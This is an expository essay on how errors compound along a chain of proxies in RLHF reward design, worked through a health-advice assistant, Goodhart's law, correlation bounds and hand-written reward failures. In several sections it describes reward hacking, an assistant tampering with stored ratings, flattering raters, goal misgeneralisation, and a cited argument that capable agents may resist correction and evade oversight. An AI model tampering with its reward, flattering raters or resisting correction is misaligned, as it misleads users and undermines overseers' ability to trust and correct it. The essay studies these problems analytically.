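# How errors build up when an AI's reward stands in for human good through a chain of proxies

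## What a proxy reward is and how proxies form a chain

A proxy reward is a measurable quantity that people use to train an AI system in place of what they actually want from it. A company that runs a chatbot wants it to help users, but can't measure helpfulness directly, so it trains the chatbot on a score that predicts which answers people will prefer. Lambert (2025) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such problems come up all the time with systems that people use directly, because people often cannot put their preferences into words. More helpful answers usually score higher, but when they don't, training still favors the answers with higher scores.

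Reinforcement learning is the form of training where that gap matters most. A system acts and receives a number, the *reward*, that grades the action. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make well-graded actions more likely. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, and it usually assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation. Lambert explains the process with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone earns more reward, so over many rounds the policy settles into doing that.

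For a language model, the situation is the prompt (the text the user has sent) and the action is the whole response. In the standard set-up, an episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the response gets a single reward. The episode does not include what happens to the user afterwards.

The *intended good* is what the people responsible for a system want it to bring about, whether or not anyone can measure it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write it as $r^*(x,y)$, the true worth of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and write the proxy reward as $\tilde r(x,y)$. They call the difference $r^*-\tilde r$ the "proxy gap", and they count a proxy as misspecified when it fails to rank responses as $r^*$ would. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses a stricter standard and counts any difference between the two values, on any prompt and response,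 as a reward error. A reward error in this sense need not harm the intended good. A proxy that scored every response exactly five points too high would be in error on all of them, but it would still rank them correctly and train the same policy as $r^*$.

### The three stages of RLHF

The best-known way to build a proxy reward for a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on a reward learned from people's judgements. The version now standard goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and video games. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. Liu, Shi and Sun's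 statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), puts supervised fine-tuning first, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people. Here that step counts as preparation, because it produces the model that RLHF starts from.

Feedback usually takes the form of comparisons. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most people find this easier than writing an ideal answer, and in some domains easier than scoring a single answer.

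The builders then fit a *reward model*, a model that predicts how raters would judge a response. Often it is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number. The fit rests on an assumption about how scores turn into choices, the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as an answer to $x$. It is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if $y_1$ leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a given prompt would change nothing. The scores can therefore rank two pieces of advice without showing whether the better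 one is good enough to give.

In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so as to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where

- $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ gives the probability of each possible response to prompt $x$;
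- $\rho$ is the distribution from which training draws its prompts;
- $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, the outer one over prompts and the inner one over the policy's own responses;
- $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, with $\phi$ for the parameters that the fit produced;
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage;
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate;
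- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of each unit of divergence.

The second term is the *KL penalty*. With $\beta = 0.1$, a divergence of 10 subtracts one point, so moving the policy that far helps only if the average score rises by more than one. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the reference model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it does not correct the score. Builders can still run into overoptimisation, which means training past the point where a rising proxy reward brings more of the intended good.

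By the start of the third stage, a fitted function stands in for both people's welfare and the raters, and this objective refers to neither.

As of late 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. Wang and colleagues treat these checkers as proxies too, because a program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning and a lucky guess. No such program exists for many of the things people ask of an assistant, such as health advice.

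### The chain behind a health assistant

In the invited talk *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as "a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap" between the result people want and the one they get. A *proxy chain* is a series that runs from the intended good to the reward used in training and the resulting policy, in which each item is a proxy for the one before it. A *link* is one step of the chain, where one quantity replaces another.

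Take an assistant that gives health advice, and suppose its builders want it to improve its users' health a year later. Its chain runs:

health a year later → a well-informed judgement of the advice → a rating given on the spot → the reward model's score → the trained policy

A user writes that she has been tired for two months and asks which vitamins to take. The AI's builders care about how she will be doing next year, but they cannot train on that because the policy needs its reward within minutes. Waiting a year would not fully solve the problem, because her health will also depend on her job and on whether she followed the advice, and nobody will ever observe how she would have fared with a different answer. So the builders replace the outcome with the judgement that a doctor with her records and enough time to think would make about the advice today. That judgement is a forecast, so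 it leaves out whatever the doctor cannot foresee.

Even that judgement is mostly an ideal, because careful review by a physician might take half an hour per answer, and training needs many thousands of comparisons. Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback that exists under any finite budget. In practice, a paid contractor or the user picks one of two answers soon after seeing them, or clicks a thumbs up or down. Lambert points out that using contractors adds the assumption that the preferences of paid raters in a controlled setting match those of the people who will later use the system.

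The replacement also changes what the feedback measures. The doctor would judge whether the advice will help, but the rater may be reporting whether the answer was pleasant to read. Casper and colleagues stress that a reward model learns from human approval, which can differ from what is good. A friendly list of supplements could easily beat a reply that asks about sleep and suggests a blood test.

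The reward model's score then replaces human ratings because there are never enough ratings. The policy keeps producing new responses as it trains, and each needs a reward. Christiano and colleagues call direct use of human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In the recipe behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. In the next stage, it scored the policy's replies to 31,000 prompts, and no rater had seen those replies. According to Lambert's account of Schulman's talk, two kinds of error can enter here. The reward model may be unable to represent the raters' preferences, or it may fit the particular sample of ratings too closely.

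The last link replaces the highest-scoring answer with the answer the policy actually gives. Nobody can score every possible reply while the user waits, so training does the search in advance and stores the result in the model's parameters. The search is imperfect, which adds an optimisation error. The earlier links make a quantity easier or quicker to obtain, but this one also selects for high scores, whether they come from good advice or from a mistake earlier in the chain.

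Replacing the human raters with an AI judge adds a link to the chain, because the policy then trains on one model's approximation of what people value. Checking a chain also tends to add proxies. Developers want a reward model that trains a good policy, but they often grade it by how accurately it predicts comparisons. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls that accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Whether the errors of several links add up or cancel depends on how they are correlated.

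### Goodhart's law

This problem is generally called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, on monetary policy, that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Two quantities that have moved together may stop doing so once somebody tries to raise one of them. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where raising the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how common very large errors are.

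Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the collapse comes about:

- *Regressional*: choosing the highest scores also chooses the errors that raised them, as with a basketball team that drafts on height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019).
- *Extremal*: hard selection leads into unusual territory, where the relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
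- *Causal*: intervening on the measure breaks its tie to the goal; informative answers may run long, to borrow a case from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), but padding an answer does not inform anyone.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with aims of its own exploits the measure, like a supplement seller who floods the assistant with favourable ratings for its product.

### Three failures that look alike

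Wang and colleagues note that the literature discusses reward hacking under several related names, including reward tampering and goal misgeneralisation. Distinguishing between them helps anyone who has to repair a system.

The reward itself may be wrong. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter when a genie granted the wish exactly as he stated it. A health assistant fails in the same way if its reward model scores reassurance above accuracy and the policy learns to reassure.

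Tampering is interference with the reward value or the records used to calculate it. Wang and colleagues associate it mainly with systems that use tools and can access their own tests or logs. An assistant with write access to the ratings database could earn more reward by changing the stored ratings, and a more accurate reward model would not prevent this.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct and intact. The policy learns a different aim that earned the same reward during training. Suppose every user in the training data lived near a clinic, and sending them there was usually the best advice. A policy that aims at health and one that just sends people to clinics would earn the same rewards. They would differ when a user writes from a ship in mid-ocean, because the second policy would still send them to a clinic.

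An auditor can often tell which failure has occurred by scoring the bad behaviour again with a clean copy of the reward. If the clean score is high, the reward is wrong. If the logged score was high but the clean score is low, the scoring was tampered with. If both scores are low, this suggests that the policy learned a different aim, though it may just lack the skill to do better. Flattery is harder to classify because an assistant that flatters its raters doesn't alter the software. It counts as tampering only if we regard the rater's opinion as part of the measuring equipment.

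### What the builder has to settle

Someone who builds or audits a reward of this kind meets the following questions, roughly in this order:

1. What should the system bring about, and can anyone write that down as a reward?
2. Where does the reward take its reading: from the world, from a sensor or from a person?
3. If from a person, what can that person judge, and what will escape them?
4. What does the feedback reveal about the things people value?
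5. How well does a reward model, or an AI judge, predict that feedback for answers nobody has rated?
6. How far should training push the policy before it stops?
7. How will anyone find out which link has failed, and which one to repair first?

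## How the errors of successive proxies combine

In the health assistant's chain, doctors' judgements predict health fairly well, ratings roughly follow those judgements, and the reward model gets most ratings right. Checking each link separately is not enough to determine how closely the trained assistant's behaviour tracks its users' health, because that also depends on whether the errors at different links are related.

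### Adding up the links

To add errors up, one has to measure them all in the same way. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, offer a measure that works for this. They use *utility* for the number that expresses how good a course of events is, and they define misalignment as the average absolute difference between the human's utility and the agent's:

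$$d(u,v)=\mathbb{E}\,|u-v|$$

Here $u$ is the human's utility, $v$ is the agent's, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what happens when the agent follows its actual policy. Because the agent cannot observe everything that matters to the human, $u$ stands for the human's expected utility given what the agent has observed. Everitt and Hutter first shift and scale both utilities to give each a mean of zero and a variance of one. Otherwise a doctor who scores advice out of 100 would seem badly misaligned with a rater who gives up to five stars, even if they agreed about every answer. An answer that is one standard deviation better than average for health but only 0.4 standard deviations better by the agent's measure contributes a difference of 0.6. The average difference can range from 0, for complete agreement, to 2.

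Everitt and Hutter prove that the value an agent brings to the human is at least the value it achieves by its own measure, minus the misalignment. This bound is informative only if the two utilities are scaled on something other than the trained policy's own behaviour, such as the reference policy's answers. If they were scaled on the trained policy's behaviour, both would average zero by construction and the inequality would hold trivially. The result is also only a lower bound, so a misaligned system can still do useful things. Everitt and Hutter thought that most AI systems of the time did, because they were not capable enough to pursue their flawed objectives very far.

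The measure extends to a chain. For each possible answer to a prompt, let $q_0$ be the user's health a year later, $q_1$ the well-informed judgement, $q_2$ the rating and $q_3$ the reward model's score. To include the trained policy, let $q_4$ be the amount by which training raised the logarithm of the answer's probability. If training solved the RLHF objective exactly, $q_4$ would equal $q_3/\beta$ minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it would match $q_3$ perfectly after scaling.

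On any single answer, the gap between $q_0$ and $q_4$ cannot exceed the sum of the gaps between neighbours. Averaging over answers gives

$$d(q_0,q_4)\;\le\; d(q_0,q_1)+d(q_1,q_2)+d(q_2,q_3)+d(q_3,q_4)$$

The total error is at most the sum of the links' errors, by the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) use the same reasoning for two links in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. When the true reward is hard to consult, they suggest building one good proxy within a known distance $\epsilon$ of it and comparing learned rewards with that proxy. A learned reward is then no further from the true reward than its distance from the proxy plus $\epsilon$. The extension to a longer chain, which uses Everitt and Hutter's measure, is derived here and comes from neither paper.

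The inequality doesn't guarantee much. If all the quantities follow a joint bell curve and each correlates 0.9 with its neighbour, every link has a misalignment of about 0.36, and the four add up to 1.43. Two unrelated quantities would have a misalignment of 1.13, so the sum doesn't rule out a final policy that has nothing to do with health. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) attributes the difficulty of alignment partly to the lack of a general theory that relates proxies to the true objective with useful guarantees.

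### Why strong links can make a weak chain

Correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, allows a more precise calculation. At 1 they move exactly together, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose each item in the health assistant's chain correlates 0.9 with the one before, a generous figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple. If the quantities are bell-shaped, the answer that scores higher on one item would also score higher on the next 86% of the time.

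If the error at each link is independent of everything earlier in the chain, the correlations multiply. Four links with correlations of 0.9 then give a correlation of $0.9^4 = 0.66$ between the two ends of the chain, and the policy favours the healthier of two answers 73% of the time.

The worst case is easier to see if each quantity is treated as an arrow, with the correlation between two quantities equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Arrows that point the same way have a correlation of 1, and arrows at right angles have a correlation of 0. *Correlation Angles and Inner Products* (Towsley, Pakianathan and Douglass, 2011) proves that these angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between the two ends of a chain is at most the sum of the angles at its links. A correlation of 0.9 is an angle of 25.8 degrees. If four such links all turn the arrow the same way, they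 turn it by 103 degrees, and the first and last quantities have a correlation of −0.23. The policy would then favour the healthier answer only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. If the later links instead turn the arrow back, the first and last quantities can correlate perfectly.

| Links, each correlating 0.9 | Ends, independent errors | Ends, worst case | Ends, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
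| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | −0.23 | 1.00 |

If the errors are independent, each link in a four-link chain must have a correlation of about 0.974 for the two ends to correlate at 0.9. To guarantee 0.9 whatever the errors are, each link must reach 0.994.

The spread in the table exists because correlation is not transitive. "Taller than" is transitive: if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, Ann is taller than Carl. Dubrovskiy (2022), in *Quasi-Triangle Inequality for Absolute Correlation Distance*, points out that even high correlation does not carry over in this way. In the data in *Paradoxes in Film Ratings*, for example, newer films tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.51) and longer films tended to get higher ratings (0.32), but newer films' ratings were, if anything, slightly lower (−0.15).

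*When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has a short proof that shows where the freedom comes from. Suppose $X$ correlates $a$ with $Y$, and $Y$ correlates $b$ with $Z$. Then

$$\rho(X,Z)=ab+c\,\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between two leftovers: the part of $X$ that $Y$ fails to predict, and the part of $Z$ that $Y$ fails to predict. With two links of 0.9 this comes to $0.81+0.19c$. Since $c$ can be anything from −1 to 1, the result can be anything from 0.62 to 1. Measuring $a$ and $b$ more precisely does not help, because neither contains any information about $c$. Two equally strong links guarantee a positive correlation between the ends only if each is above 0.71.

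An auditor runs into this problem when the figures come from different places. For example, a hospital may have compared doctors' judgements with later health, while a labelling company compared ratings with doctors' judgements. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) gives the strength that two such correlations must have to guarantee a given correlation between the first and last measures. If the correlations are weaker than that, somebody has to collect both ratings and health outcomes for the same answers.

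The product is a defensible first guess. The LessWrong post also proves that if the three arrows point in random directions, subject to the two known correlations, the expected correlation between the first and last is exactly $ab$. But its author concedes in the comments that the estimate is useful only to someone who knows nothing else about the quantities. Builders usually know who the raters are and what instructions they had, which gives them some idea of which errors are likely to recur.

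### Errors that add, cancel or recur

It is simpler here to count errors in points on a common scale. The policy's preference for an answer equals the answer's effect on health plus four errors, one per link. The typical size of the total then depends on how the four vary together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4)=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(e_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(e_i,e_j)$$

The covariance terms are positive for two errors that tend to point the same way and negative for two that tend to point in opposite ways. If four unrelated errors each have a standard deviation of one point, their total has a standard deviation of two points, because they often partly offset one another by chance. A correlation of just 0.1 between every pair raises that to 2.3 points. If the same error occurs four times, the standard deviation of the total is four points.

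Unrelated errors include the doctor's missing lab result and the rater who clicks the wrong button. Misclicks mostly average out when a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons. The model fits what the raters have in common, so it may come closer to their considered view than any single rating does, but it will also fit any mistake they share.

Shared errors are more dangerous, and they can make individual links look better. Suppose the reviewing doctors and the raters are both a little too easily won over by a confident, reassuring tone. An auditor who compares the ratings with the doctors' judgements will then find close agreement, partly because both contain the same mistake. Only a comparison with the patients' health would reveal the mistake, but that takes a year and the builders have probably skipped it.

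The worst case in the table corresponds to an extreme version of this. If health and reassurance are treated as unrelated qualities, the judgement gives health a weight of 0.90 and reassurance 0.44. The weights are 0.62 and 0.78 for the rating, 0.22 and 0.98 for the score, and −0.23 and 0.97 for the policy. Each step looks modest, but a repeated bonus for reassurance could only bring the correlation with health close to zero. To get below zero, some link has to penalize answers for being good for health, as a reward model might if it had learned that raters dislike hearing that they need a colonoscopy. A negative correlation therefore requires something more specific than a common bias, and builders can look for it directly.

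Errors can also cancel, sometimes because a builder has arranged it. If raters give an answer one undeserved point for every hundred words, and the builder subtracts one point per hundred words from the reward, the two errors offset each other and the chain is more accurate than its rating link. This works only where the raters' bias matches the penalty. A patient who takes five medicines may need a long answer, and there the penalty subtracts points that the answer deserved. If the company later teaches its raters to ignore length, the penalty becomes an error that nothing offsets, which is one reason to choose carefully which link to repair.

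Errors can also cancel without anyone planning it. A doctor may recommend an exercise programme that would work if followed, without knowing that this user will never follow it. The user knows, and gives the answer a thumbs down. In the formula with the leftovers, $c$ is positive here because the rating contains information about her future health that the doctor's judgement missed. So the rating can track her health better than the judgement it is supposed to stand for.

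### What later links cannot restore

In that example the user contributed knowledge of her own. When a link receives nothing except the output of the link before, it can lose information about the intended good but cannot gain any. This is the *data processing inequality*, a standard result of information theory. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies it to human feedback. In Cao's model people have values $U$, form a judgement $H$ from them and express it as feedback $Y$, all in some publicly known context $S$. Then

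$$I(U;Y\mid S)\;\le\;\min\{\,I(U;H\mid S),\; I(H;Y\mid S)\,\}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The feedback can carry no more information about a person's values than the step that transmits less. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, however much thought went into it. Wang and colleagues describe the same loss more generally as the compression of rich human intent into evaluators with few dimensions.

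Cao derives a minimum error from this limit. If there are $M$ equally likely possibilities for what a person wants, and a wrong guess costs one unit, then any learner's average loss is at least

$$1-\frac{C+\log 2}{\log M}$$

where $C$ is the most that the feedback can carry. Take a user who might have any of 1,024 sets of priorities, which would take ten bits to specify, and feedback that carries four. The learner guesses wrong at least half the time, because $1-(4+1)/10=0.5$. Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot beat this bound while the capacity of the feedback and the complexity of the values stay the same. Once training has used up what the feedback contains about values, Cao argues, further optimisation tends to fit quirks of the feedback process, which would be consistent with the flattery and reward hacking that others have observed.

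The condition about fixed capacity matters a good deal in practice. A second rater who knows different things, a question about why the user disliked an answer, or a phone call to the user a month later each brings in new data by another route. The inequality does not rule out that such data helps.

A less obvious source is the language model from which the builders made the reward model, which has already learned from a great deal of medical text. If a rater overlooks a dangerous combination of two drugs, the reward model may still mark the answer down because it learned about the interaction before it was trained on any ratings. Real chains are therefore leakier than Cao's model, and this leak helps with facts that are written down somewhere. It helps much less with what a particular user would give up for another year of good health, if she has told nobody.

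### Does unavoidable error call for a limit on training?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, join the errors of training to the errors of specification in one argument, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs "a principled limit" on optimisation. Their first target is the belief that a trained model actually satisfies the objective its builders gave it, which they name the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. They reject it with a standard decomposition from learning theory:

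$$\mathcal L(\hat f)-\mathcal L(f^*)=\underbrace{\mathcal L(\hat f)-\mathcal L(\tilde f)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{\mathcal L(\tilde f)-\mathcal L(f_\Theta)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\mathcal L(f_\Theta)-\mathcal L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}$$

$\mathcal L$ is the loss over all the cases the model will handle in use, and lower is better. $f^*$ is the best function of any kind, $f_\Theta$ is the best that the chosen type of model can represent, $\tilde f$ is the best fit to the training sample, and $\hat f$ is the model that training produces. The two reward-model errors Schulman described correspond to the approximation and estimation terms. Maier and colleagues argue that all three terms are above zero in practice, so the model almost surely misses its objective.

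Maier and colleagues also consider misspecification. Human preferences are vague and depend on context, so any explicit objective $\mathcal M$ differs from the true goal $\mathcal G$. Results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and later by El-Mhamdi and Majka, suggest that either the weak or the strong form of Goodhart's law sets in if very large values are more common in the discrepancy $\mathcal M-\mathcal G$ than in the goal itself. Nobody can check this condition in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. Maier and colleagues call the strong, harmful form "a plausible default", since a complex goal leaves many dimensions in which the discrepancy can grow. For increasingly autonomous systems, they expect it to end in loss of control, because a capable agent with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and resist correction.

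The early steps are sound except for one detail that affects how errors combine. The optimisation term can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that each of the three terms is zero or more. The term compares two models on new cases, and a model whose training stopped short of the best fit to its sample often does better on those cases than the best fit would. If the best fit errs on 12% of new cases and the model that stopped early errs on 10%, the optimisation term is minus two percentage points and cancels part of the estimation error. The sum still cannot fall below zero, so their rejection of the assumption holds.

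An error above zero can be very small, and it can be harmless, such as five extra points added to every answer. The argument that a discrepancy will make optimisation harmful therefore depends on the claim about extreme values. Maier and colleagues offer a plausibility argument for that claim and acknowledge that the theorems cover specific families of distributions. Not knowing which regime applies is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the harmful one is the default. If the goal has a lowest possible value, the theorems' worst outcome, an unbounded loss, cannot occur, though a steep decline still can.

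The last step is weaker. Even if nobody can tell beforehand where further training starts to do harm, builders might notice when they get there by pausing now and then to have doctors assess fresh answers. Maier and colleagues reply that loss of control is irreversible and that a capable system may evade oversight before anyone reacts. That reply depends on the system being an agent with aims of its own, and it has much less force for an assistant that answers one question at a time and that its company can switch off. They propose stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model. But if builders don't know the breaking point, they can't tell how much margin they are leaving, and any limit might lie beyond the danger or far short of it.

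The argument does support the more modest claim that reducing the technical errors of training will not close the gap between the proxy and the intended good. Past some point it may widen the gap, because a better optimiser is also better at finding flaws in its objective. Builders who don't know how the gap behaves at the extremes have reason to stop optimising well before the proxy reward levels off, and to check outcomes with a method that doesn't depend on the same chain of proxies.

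### Averages over a fixed set of answers

Every figure for the health assistant's chain, including the correlation of 0.66 and the misalignment of 0.36, is an average over a particular set of answers, usually ones that an earlier version of the assistant gave. Training changes which answers the assistant gives, so the figures may not hold afterwards. Everitt and Hutter account for this in their definition by averaging over the agent's actual behaviour, which means each new policy requires a new measurement.

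A proxy's correlation with health can fall sharply even if nothing about the chain changes. Suppose the proxy and health both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.66 over all answers. If training leaves only the answers that score in the top 1% on the proxy, those answers will be much healthier on average than the full set. Among them, however, the correlation between the proxy and health is only 0.26, because the remaining differences in score mainly reflect error.

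Rare errors can cause more trouble. Suppose the proxy overrates one kind of answer by three standard deviations, and that kind makes up one answer in a thousand. This adds 0.003 to the misalignment, too little for any audit to detect. If training makes it half of all the assistant's answers, the same error adds 1.5 on the original scale. Gleave and colleagues account for this with a factor $K$, which must be at least the greatest ratio between how often a trained policy produces a behaviour and how often that behaviour occurs in the comparison set. Their upper limit on the reward that a policy loses is proportional to $K$, which is at least 500 in this example. *STARC* (2023) criticises even this guarantee. It argues that the important quantity in practice is the loss relative to the total reward available, and proves that the distance Gleave and colleagues use does not limit this relative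 loss.

Training also tends to move the policy towards the errors, since it selects for high scores whatever their source. According to *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026), the policy can exploit overrated answers especially where the reward model was trained on few ratings. Retraining the reward model on the new answers corrects errors in how it scores them, but by then the policy may have shifted to other answers that nobody has rated. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the true reward lost in this way and uses it to explain why combining several reward models helps.

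Whether a small error in a proxy does serious damage depends on how much the policy can exploit it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy slightly rewards reaching an intermediate goal that matters only as a step towards the real one. The policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the intermediate goal and never reaches the real one. Similarly, a health assistant that earned a small bonus whenever a user came back with another question could score well by never fully resolving the user's problem.

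Errors of the same size can also have opposite effects. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses a simplified policy and finds that underrating a mediocre answer can speed up learning if the policy gives that answer often and would otherwise get stuck on it. For a health assistant, such an answer might be the stock advice to see a doctor. Errors on answers that the initial policy almost never gives have a negligible effect, at least for a while. The proof of that result limits how likely the misgraded answers can be at the start, and this limit shrinks exponentially with training time.

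## Stating the goal and writing a reward by hand

The builders of the health assistant took their users' health a year later as the intended good. A different goal would have changed every later link. If the user who has been tired for two months is anaemic, a blood test would serve her *welfare*, meaning how well her life goes. It would probably also match her *informed preference*, meaning what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think. But she might well *choose* a list of supplements over a laboratory form, and her *approval*, given as a thumbs up or down, might favour whichever reply was kinder.

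Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, gives a longer list of things that can count as a person's values: choices and dispositions to choose, attitudes such as desires and intentions, the values the brain unconsciously assigns to actions, and dispositions to enjoy things or find them rewarding. To choose among them, Butlin proposes that a set of values is a good target only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasure, satisfied desires, or a list of goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. Butlin uses the list of goods as a rough check, and is wary of any target that rates a life of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation highly.

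Butlin applies the test to the human reward function, which he defines as a person's innate disposition to treat things such as food, company or injury as good or bad when learning. A life high in this reward would include good relationships and little physical suffering. If progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some researchers think, it would also include knowledge and skill. But brain stimulation might produce just as much reward, and people may have several such functions, or none.

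Approval does worse on Butlin's test, since someone could give every answer a thumbs up while their untreated illness got worse. Health does better, but it is only part of a good life. An assistant that considers only health might tell a nurse to give up the night shifts that pay her rent. So even health, the first item in the assistant's chain, is arguably a proxy for welfare, and the builders should write down what it leaves out.

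### The case against preferences

Most alignment researchers try to align AI with human preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this the "preferentist" approach and argue, among other objections, that a single number cannot represent everything people feel about their options. A patient choosing between a drug that gives her more months to live and one that leaves her mind clearer may find neither better, even if the first drug gave her an extra week. If she were indifferent between the drugs, the extra week would decide her choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call her state a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people show such gaps. A reward function cannot represent one, because if it scores the two drugs equally, the extra week has to break the tie.

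Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons. One rater may prefer an answer because it is accurate and another because it is kind. A comparison records the same click for both, although the two raters would disagree about an answer that was accurate and blunt. Preferences also change with time and context, so it's unclear which of a person's preferences an assistant should satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people affected. A health assistant would then have to meet something like the standards of a good medical adviser, even when its user would prefer a particular pill.

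Defenders of preferences can answer much of this, partly with points that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede. Every way of representing preferences has to trade expressiveness against simplicity and ease of computation, and reward functions are useful because they are compact. Defenders can also replace raw choices with informed preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend inferring how people would act if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". And somebody has to score answers against the standards of a good adviser before those standards can be used to train a policy. Using them changes the question raters answer, probably for the better, but the ratings still have to pass through the rest of the chain.

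The disagreement matters less for narrow tasks, where Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning as long as people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Choosing a painkiller for a mild headache probably qualifies, but choosing between the two drugs above does not. In that case, the assistant could describe both drugs without ranking them.

### The right ranking with the wrong risks

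Once the builders have a target, the most direct approach is to write the reward themselves, with so many points for each outcome. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, uses a self-driving car to show how this can fail even when the points put the outcomes in the right order. Reaching the destination scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and crashing scores −50. Few people would quarrel with that ranking. But a car that arrives nine times out of ten and crashes the tenth time has an average score of

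$$0.9\times 10 + 0.1\times(-50) = 4$$

Training would therefore favour this car over one that stays parked, while most people would rather leave it in the garage.

With these points, driving scores higher on average than parking until the risk of a crash reaches one in six. If people would accept at most one crash in 100,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about a million points. The three outcomes rank the same with either penalty, so checking the ranking cannot reveal the mistake. Even if the penalty is right, training may not use its full value, because some algorithms clip rewards, which caps their size. With a cap of one point, a million-point penalty would count for no more than the reward for arriving.

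Real reward functions have had worse faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and could do this kind of calculation for nine of them. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. This can happen if, for example, a car earns one point for each of four stretches of road and then loses one for crashing, which leaves it with three points while a parked car has none.

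The other two reward functions ranked the outcomes correctly but set the acceptable crash rate far too high. The researchers estimated that even the stricter one would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

One objection to a heavy penalty for crashing is that the car may never learn to drive. Early in training it crashes often, so the best policy it can find is to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, which leaves the final objective unchanged.

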